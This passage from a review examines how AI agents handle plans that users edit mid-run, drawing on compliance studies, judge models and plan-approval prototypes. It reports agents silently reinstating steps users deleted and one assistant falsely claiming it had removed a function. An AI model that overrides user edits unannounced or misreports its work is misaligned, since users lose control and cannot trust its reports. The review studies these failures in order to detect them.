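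1. Navigate the code to find the likely source of the bug.
2. Reproduce the bug with a new test.
3. Patch the code.
4. Validate the patch with tests.

Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. They compared the standard plan with seven alternatives. One had no plan. Five each made one change to the standard plan: omitting the reproduction phase, omitting validation, adding existing tests, adding a summary, or putting the patch before reproduction. The last repeated the standard plan every five steps.

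They scored each run in three ways. If Φ is the set of phases in the plan and A is the set of phases the agent carried out, then

coverage = |Φ ∩ A| / |Φ|

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ A|

order = L / |Φ|,

where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances are in the right order. Coverage falls when the agent skips a phase, and fidelity falls when it adds one. The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together. For example, an agent that reproduces the bug before navigating the code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 1 for fidelity and 0.75 for order. Its overall score is about 0.91.

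When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still sometimes reproduced the bug. They did so less consistently than when they had no plan, so leaving the phase out had some effect. The DeepSeek models almost never added it back, but they also tended to skip reproduction when they had no plan.

Changing the order gave a clearer result. When the plan put the patch before reproduction, Devstral-small usually kept the old order. In runs that fixed the bug, its order score was 0.75, the score for carrying out all four phases in the original order. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from navigation to the patch, as the new plan required.

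The order score can be misleading on its own, however. DeepSeek-V3 carried out its phases in the right order but scored only 0.67, lower than Devstral-small, because it skipped some phases, which lowers the order score as well as coverage. Fidelity falls when an agent adds any kind of phase, so a low fidelity score doesn't show whether the agent brought back the deleted phase or added a different one, such as running existing tests. Liu and colleagues had to trace the sequence of phases to find out. The scores also don't measure how often an agent repeats a phase or whether it explains why it departed from the plan.

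DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about habits because, after the researchers removed reproduction, the model produced badly formatted tool calls in 349 cases and many runs ended early. The four models are also weaker than the best models of 2026, which may follow plans more closely.

The larger problem here is that nobody edited a plan during these runs. The agents received the altered plan at the start and couldn't know that a phase had been removed. Leaving reproduction out of the plan didn't forbid it, so Devstral-small may have treated it as an ordinary part of fixing a bug. A user who deletes a step during a run gives a much stronger signal, but these experiments can't show whether that would stop the agent from doing the step anyway.

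### Checking the version before saving

The standard solution to the lost-update problem is to give the plan a version number, which the program raises after every change. When the agent saves its copy, it must send the number of the version it read. If the user has changed the plan since then, the numbers differ and the program rejects the save. The agent must then read the new plan and apply its change to that.

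The check doesn't protect the user's edit if the agent responds by fetching the new number and sending the old text again. In a safer design, the agent records progress by sending "mark s3 as done", and ordinary code changes that one field, instead of the agent saving the whole plan.

When both the user and the agent have changed the steps, the program can compare both versions with the one the agent originally read. If s4 was in that version, is missing from the user's and is unchanged in the agent's, the user deleted it and the program can leave it out. Without the earlier version, the program couldn't tell whether the user had deleted s4 or the agent had added it. The combined plan can still be faulty, for example if the agent has added a step that needs prices in euros, so the program should check the dependencies again after combining the changes.

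The agent should also check the plan's version before each action, or it could start s4 just after the user deleted it. This check deals with old copies of the plan, including those held by sub-agents, but it doesn't ensure that a model follows the plan it has just read.

### Keeping a record of edits

To treat an edit as a constraint, the agent needs a record of it outside the plan. Without one, it may later add back a conversion step that the user deleted, treating it as a new step.

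Zhu tested a record of this kind that lists every requirement and marks the withdrawn ones as cancelled instead of erasing them. Before the model writes the program, ordinary code turns the list into one instruction containing only the requirements still in force. With the smaller model, this reduced the rate at which withdrawn functions appeared in the program by 19.2 percentage points, compared with checking the output and asking the model to try again on the same token budget.

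A one-sentence note telling the model about the cancellation achieved only about a third of that reduction. This is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found, that merely mentioning a rejected change can cause errors. Showing the model a clean copy of the edited plan, and keeping the list of deleted steps in the program that checks the model's work, is probably better. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar benefit when they replaced the series of corrections given to a web agent with one up-to-date instruction.

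Wu and colleagues also propose a record of active and cancelled requirements for coding agents, but they haven't tested it. Zhu's requirements were unusually easy to check because a program either contains a function or it doesn't. A requirement like "Keep the summary short" would be harder to check.

### Reminders and training

Repeating the plan should help if a long run has pushed it far back in the context. When Liu and colleagues repeated it every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs, but the overall compliance score rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. The reminders may have kept those three agents focused on the bug without changing which phases they carried out.

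Tack and colleagues tested a reminder that stated everything the user currently wanted. In database tasks where the user switched to a different request, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% the model achieved when given only the final request. The researchers wrote these reminders from a perfect record of the user's wishes, which a real agent wouldn't have. A program that takes its reminders from the original plan will keep bringing back what the user removed.

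Developers can also train models to handle changes better. Chen and colleagues trained four fairly small models to answer a full conversation as they would have answered the final request alone. Average accuracy rose by 10.8 points, but the method was no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the user had proposed a change and then dropped it. *StateWise* (2026) reports that training on changing requirements reduced how often models returned to withdrawn ones by 8 to 22 points compared with a simpler training method. It also made the models worse at following some other instructions. Blending the trained model with the original removed that harm but also removed the improvement.

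### Comparing actions with the edited plan

If an agent still follows an old habit, something has to detect it. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to judge agents' work. One judge checks whether each action matches the agent's plan, while others assess plan quality, tool use and other aspects of the run. In a test on 59 runs, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 154.

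Those figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how many ignored edits such a judge would catch. They also don't show how often it would raise a false alarm. The judge compares actions with the agent's latest plan, including any revision the agent made itself. If the agent put s4 back in the plan and then ran it, its actions would match the plan. To catch that, the judge would have to compare the actions with the plan as the user left it.

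Rules can do some of this work without a language model. Liu and colleagues wrote code that sorted an agent's actions into the four phases, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 320 actions. An agent preparing the price report could use similar code to spot a call to a currency converter after the user has deleted s4, though the code might miss a conversion inside a longer script. The check has to run before any action that is hard to undo, such as sending an email.

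### When is it right to depart from an edit?

An agent shouldn't always follow the edited plan exactly. Some edits conflict with the goal. For example, the user might delete s4 when the report still has to rank competitors whose prices are in different currencies. A rewritten step may also rely on a website that no longer exists, or require an action the agent doesn't have permission to take.

The bug-fixing study shows that an agent can do worse by following an edited plan, but also by returning to its usual one. Removing the reproduction phase generally led to fewer successful fixes, so an agent that added it back might have been helping the user. But some bugs were fixed only when the agent skipped that phase, because otherwise it wrote a faulty test and kept changing the patch to satisfy it. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

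However, they judged success by whether the patch worked, and a user may care about other things. Someone might delete the reproduction step because the test takes an hour or sends requests to a paid service. The agent can't see those reasons in the code, so finding a better method is a weak justification for overriding an edit, though it is a good reason to suggest the method to the user. The agent has a much stronger justification for overriding an edit when it can't carry out the edited step.

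Whatever its reason for undoing an edit, the agent should tell the user. Otherwise the user will read the report believing the prices are in local currencies, and may pass that mistake on to others. They may also make further edits based on a plan the agent isn't following. A short message is enough: "You deleted the currency conversion. I used it anyway because the ranking needs a single currency." The user can then accept the conversion or supply a fact the agent was missing.

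When the agent should tell the user depends on what it is about to do. It can read one more web page and tell the user afterwards, but it should ask before sending an email that the user removed from the plan.

The message also shouldn't rely only on the model's report of its own work. Zhu's assistant sometimes reported removing a function that was still there. Ordinary code can compare the edited plan with the current plan and the log of actions, then list the differences for the model to explain. The comparison also catches lost updates, which the model can't report because it never saw the user's edit.

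## Should the agent show its revised plan before continuing?

Even an agent that respects an edit usually has to change something else in the plan. After the user deletes s4, the agent may rewrite s5 to compare prices in local currencies, which the user didn't ask for. It can handle that extra change in four ways:

| Option | What the user sees | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Continue silently | Nothing, unless they reread the plan | Carries on |
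| Continue and notify | "I changed s5 to use local currencies" | Carries on |
| Show the differences | The old and new wording of s5, next to the deleted s4 | Carries on unless the user objects |
| Wait for approval | The same comparison, with buttons to accept or reject it | Runs no affected step until the user answers |

With the last option, the revised plan is a plan proposal. No experiment has compared the four options after a user edit. The closest evidence comes from small studies of prototypes in which people changed plans during a run, and from a larger experiment in which people edited plans before the run.

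### What a proposal can catch, and what it costs

Showing the revised plan lets the user correct the agent if it misread an edit. Someone who deleted s4 because they disliked its exchange rate would see "local currencies" in the new s5 and object at once. Otherwise, they would probably discover the mistake in the finished report.

Showing the revised plan also reveals knock-on changes. A user who removes one line may not expect the main calculation to change, or the chart and summary that use it. Showing the plan matters most before an action the agent can't undo. Correcting the currency means editing one line of the plan before s8 sends the report, but afterwards it means writing to everyone who received it.

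However, the agent may sit idle while it waits. Many of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues' web agent, wanted to run tasks in the background. One said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". A revised plan that appears while the user is in a meeting can delay the report by an hour.

Frequent requests may also teach people to click "accept" without reading. That could be worse than not asking, because the agent would then treat an unchecked plan as approved.

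A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether people read what they approve. Asking is worthwhile if

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the revision is wrong, q is the chance that the user notices, L is the loss if they don't, and c is the cost of the interruption. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent misread the edit, and a wrong report would waste 60 minutes. If the user would notice the mistake 90% of the time, asking saves 16.2 minutes on average. If they would notice it only 10% of the time, it saves 1.8 minutes, which may be less than the interruption costs.

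### How four prototypes present a revision

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu et al., 2024) describes an agent that works inside a researcher's project document. The plan appears there as a list, and the user can edit each step or assign it to themselves or the agent. If an edit means that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa automatically replaces them. In the paper's example, the user changes a step from finding a starting set of papers to finding prominent authors, so Cocoa removes the next step, which searched for papers similar to that set.

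The new steps appear in the document, where the user can change them before running them. The user can run steps one at a time or tell the agent to pause after the current one, and the agent stops whenever it reaches a step assigned to the user. But someone who has pressed "Run all" may not look at the new steps before the agent reaches them. Cocoa's method could also replace more steps than it needs to. After the user deletes s4, it might replace s5 to s8 when rewriting s5 would be enough.

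AMBIPOM, a graph-based prototype that He and colleagues built, lists the added and removed steps in its chat panel when its planning model revises a plan. In their study, one participant still asked for a "visual difference" after each revision.

Magentic-UI waits for the user to approve a plan before running it. The user can edit the plan directly or ask for changes in a message. The agent then produces an updated plan for review, and this repeats until the user accepts one. If the agent decides during the run that it needs a new plan, it returns to the planning stage and asks for approval again.

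PLOVER, which Venkatesan and colleagues designed for corrections during a run, has the most detailed display. It keeps the current plan separate from the proposed one and can show them side by side, with a short list of the updated steps. A status bar marks the plan as draft, proposed or locked. When the agent keeps repeating actions that don't change the screen, it stops the step and proposes a recovery step with a brief reason.

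PLOVER also shows a summary of what the agent thinks the user wants and updates it after every revision. This could be especially useful when the agent misreads an edit. If the summary read "Compare prices in local currencies", a user who only disliked the exchange rate could spot the mistake without working out what the new s5 does.

### Does human involvement improve the result?

The most encouraging figures come from PLOVER's evaluation, where human help improved the results on 23 of the 26 computer tasks that the agent hadn't fully completed on its own. All 10 partial successes became full ones, and only 3 of the 16 failures remained failures. Each intervention typically took less than 30 seconds.

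Some of that improvement may have come from trying again. The 26 tasks came from a set of 38 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had failed in an earlier evaluation. Venkatesan and colleagues' agent completed the other 12 without help, though the earlier evaluation used a different system. The comparison doesn't include a second unassisted run of the 26 tasks, which would have shown how many succeed on a retry.

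Because the paper's first author made the interventions, the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would have understood the proposals. It also doesn't isolate the effect of showing them, since an agent that received the same corrections and applied them silently might have done just as well.

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI with language models simulating the user, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web research and work with files. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question.

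Besides reviewing plans, these simulated users answered the agent's requests for help and supplied the final answer if the agent had none. The user with the human-written plans supplied the answer in 18% of tasks, so approving plans may account for only part of the gain. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real users can step in at any time, but real users also get tired and skim. The plans were also short, with a median of two steps, compared with eight in the price report.

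In Cocoa's lab study, 16 researchers each worked on two tasks from their own projects. The participants found Cocoa easier to steer than a chat window with the same underlying agent, and about as easy to use. The chat version had no editable plan, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing the plan from that of assigning steps or correcting intermediate results. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a version that showed an editable plan before starting would have been another strong comparison.

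### Do people notice a faulty plan?

The largest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), had more discouraging results. (This He is not the lead author of the AMBIPOM paper.) It gave 248 people an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. The assistant planned six everyday tasks and carried them out with simulated tools. Three of the six initial plans were faulty.

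About half the participants could edit the plan before the run, while the others had to use it unchanged. In each group, some could approve or correct every action during the run. All participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The percentages below combine the study's published group averages. The trust column includes only participants who couldn't edit the plan, because they all judged the same plan.

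| Task | First plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, fixed plan | Correct result, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Faulty | 84% | 0% | 12% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 94% | 43% | 44% |
| Set and change an alarm | Sound | 95% | 92% | 79% |
| Book a return flight | Sound | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 15% | 12% |

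On average, participants trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust was almost unrelated to whether a plan was good. Being able to edit the plan didn't make their judgments more accurate, and for the alarm task it made them less accurate.

The credit card plan usually led to the right result despite its faults, so trusting it wasn't always a mistake. The currency task is a clearer case of misplaced trust. Its plan put both exchanges into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange and every run with the fixed plan failed. Even so, 84% of participants trusted the plan. It looked reasonable to anyone who didn't know or had forgotten how the assistant handled a step. Similarly, "Compute the changes in euros" looks reasonable after s4 is deleted, unless the reader remembers that s4 supplied the euros.

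Editing helped with the currency task, where users could split the step in two, but it lowered the average quality of the sound plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale, depending on the task and group. Editing had a statistically significant effect on the final result only in the currency and alarm tasks, and in opposite directions. Participants who could edit plans also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration.

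The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant often chose an unsuitable itinerary from a list while carrying it out. Reviewing the plan beforehand would not have revealed that mistake. About 22% of participants who could correct individual actions got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who couldn't.

Participants who had more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the assistant had produced the right result.

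If people noticed a wrong revision only as often as these participants distrusted a faulty plan (about 13% of the time), asking for approval in the earlier example would save 2.3 minutes. That rate is probably too low for a user edit, because the participants were judging a whole plan that somebody else had written, while a user who has just deleted s4 knows which part to look at. Highlighting s5 should help further. But the experiment gives good reason to doubt that people will find the faults in a plausible plan just because they are shown it.

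### Checking declines as people get tired

In the AMBIPOM study, He and colleagues asked 13 people from one research lab to correct faulty plans and use them to answer questions. Ten usually inspected the plan before running it. The other three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to change.

The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes. Participants often checked intermediate results at the start, but later they tended to accept answers that looked plausible. He and colleagues attribute this change to fatigue, although they observed it without measuring how often people checked.

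They also report that trust grew as checking declined, but their trust ratings don't show that anyone's opinion changed, because the two questions were about different things. Participants' average rating was 3.62 out of 7 before the study, when they were asked about information from language models in general, and 5.54 afterwards, when they were asked about AMBIPOM's tools for merging and splitting steps.

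Participants did not reach correct answers more often with better editing tools. They did so in 71% of tasks with the basic version of the system and 64% with the full version, which let them revise selected parts of the plan and merge or split steps automatically. He and colleagues conclude that such tools move the user's effort from writing the plan to checking it. They recommend that systems preview changes and automatically warn users about risks such as a step whose inputs don't match.

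A warning of this kind depends less on the user's attention. When the user deletes s4, ordinary code can report that s5 has lost its input, however tired the user is. The user still has to decide what to do about the problem but doesn't have to find it.

### How often do people edit plans or just accept them?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 104 of the 121 people who could edit the six plans changed at least one. They used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the button for splitting a step 126 times. The study doesn't give a comparable count for rewording.

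In the Magentic-UI study, 7 of the 12 participants edited plans before a run to add their own preferences, and 10 changed something during a run, with mixed success. Three complained that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes.

These rates probably overstate how often people edit plans in everyday use. He, Demartini and Gadiraju paid a small bonus for every good plan, and Mozannar and colleagues introduced participants to the editing features before they began. Neither study shows how often people doing ordinary work would accept a plan without reading it.

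The Magentic-UI participants also disagreed about approvals. Three found it excessive to have to approve the revised plan after requesting the change themselves, while three wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. One person was in both groups, and an agent can meet both requests by showing what it changed without stopping for approval. Four participants wanted a third choice besides approving or rejecting an action. Likewise, a plan proposal should let the user correct the new s5 directly instead of rejecting it and explaining why.

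### What current products do

Published descriptions of commercial products mostly cover the stage before the agent starts. GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Deep Research present a plan in a conversation, where the user can review it and request changes in writing, according to He and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also report that Google's Deep Research can produce a new plan from the user's written feedback. According to Mozannar and colleagues, OpenAI's Deep Research asks clarifying questions first, while GitHub Copilot Workspace offered a plan that users could edit directly.

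These accounts come from researchers, not the companies' documentation, and the products may have changed since. The accounts also don't cover whether a product asks for approval again when the user edits an accepted plan during a run.

The Cursor forum threads described earlier show why that matters. If a manual edit doesn't always reach a running agent, the user can't assume the agent will follow the plan on screen. Claude Code's checkpoints let the user return to an earlier state, but the user must first notice that something has gone wrong.

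### A display for the deletion of s4

A useful proposal would separate the user's change from the agent's. Suppose that s2 returned prices in dollars and yen, so the agent knows the conversion wasn't redundant. It could show this:

| Part of the proposal | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Your change | Deleted s4, "Convert both sets of prices to euros" |
| My change | s5: "Compute the changes in euros" becomes "Compute the percentage change in each competitor's own currency" |
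| Why | s5 needed the euro prices that s4 would have produced |
| My assumption | You want to compare prices in local currencies |
| Unchanged | s3, s6, s7 and s8 |
| Your options | Accept, edit s5, convert the prices another way, or restore s4 |

The agent has to compare the original plan with the edited plan to find the user's change, then compare the edited plan with the revised plan to find its own.

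Comparing only the original plan with the revised one would be simpler, but it can hide the most serious mistake. If the user deleted s4 and the agent put it back, those two plans would be identical and the display would show no changes. With two comparisons, the user would see "Your change: deleted s4" and, below it, "My change: restored s4".

The stated assumption is also easier for the user to judge than the wording of s5. Most people know whether they want local currencies, even if they have forgotten which steps depend on the conversion. The list of unchanged steps is shorter than the steps themselves, but it should include a warning if a step's result now means something different, as with s6, which will now draw percentages.

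The agent can keep working while it waits for the user's answer. It needs last year's prices for the report whichever option the user chooses, so it can run step s3, which fetches them, and pause only before s5. The proposal causes no delay if the user answers by then, and otherwise the agent has still done all the work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### Should the agent ask only about important revisions?

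One compromise is for the agent to ask for approval if a revision affects the goal, an irreversible action or a step the user edited. It shows any other revision and continues without waiting.

Magentic-UI already does something similar for individual actions. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent asks before uploading a file, for example, but not before scrolling. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

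The user study gives this approach some support. Four of the 12 participants endorsed approvals for high-risk actions such as payments, while six thought the agent didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart. But a label for a type of action can't reflect differences in risk within that type. For example, emailing the price report to a colleague for comments is much less risky than emailing it to a client.

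A graded rule is harder to apply to plan revisions because "touches" could mean only the steps the agent changes, or also every later step that depends on them.

| Agent's revision after the user deletes s4 | Counting only changed steps | Counting dependent steps too |
|---|---|---|
| Restore s4 | Ask | Ask |
| Add a step called "Put all prices in EUR" | Don't ask | Ask |
| Rewrite s5 for local currencies | Don't ask | Ask |
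| Give the chart in s6 a clearer title | Don't ask | Ask |

The narrow reading doesn't cover a renamed version of the deleted step. It also lets the agent rewrite s5 based on a guess about what the user wanted, unless the request specified euros and the agent recognises that the goal has changed. The broad reading covers both cases, but every pending step in the price report leads to the email, so the agent would have to ask about everything, including the title of a chart.

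A more practical version would treat a revision as touching the user's edit if it restores what the edit removed or repairs something the edit broke. The agent would then ask about the first three revisions in the table, but not the chart title. It could ask about an irreversible action just before running it, instead of every time a revision might affect it. Before sending the email, it would show the recipient, the report and any plan changes the user hadn't yet approved.

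With this version, deleting s4 leads to at most two requests, one about s5 and one before the email. Several edits in a row could still produce many proposals, so the agent might wait until the user has stopped editing and then combine its proposals. Two Magentic-UI participants similarly said they would prefer to answer several questions in one interruption.

The main assumption behind a graded rule is that people read requests more carefully when they receive fewer. That is plausible, but the studies here don't test it. The AMBIPOM participants checked less as they got tired, but they had been solving difficult problems for an hour or more, and the number of approval requests may have contributed little. *Plan-Then-Execute* involved only six plans per person, and most participants still trusted the faulty ones.

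Nobody has also measured how accurately an agent would apply the rule. Code can check whether a revision changes a step that the user edited, but a language model would often have to judge whether the revision changes the goal. If the model wrongly classified local currencies as a minor detail, the agent would continue without asking. Nobody has compared a graded rule with an agent that always asks or one that only notifies the user.
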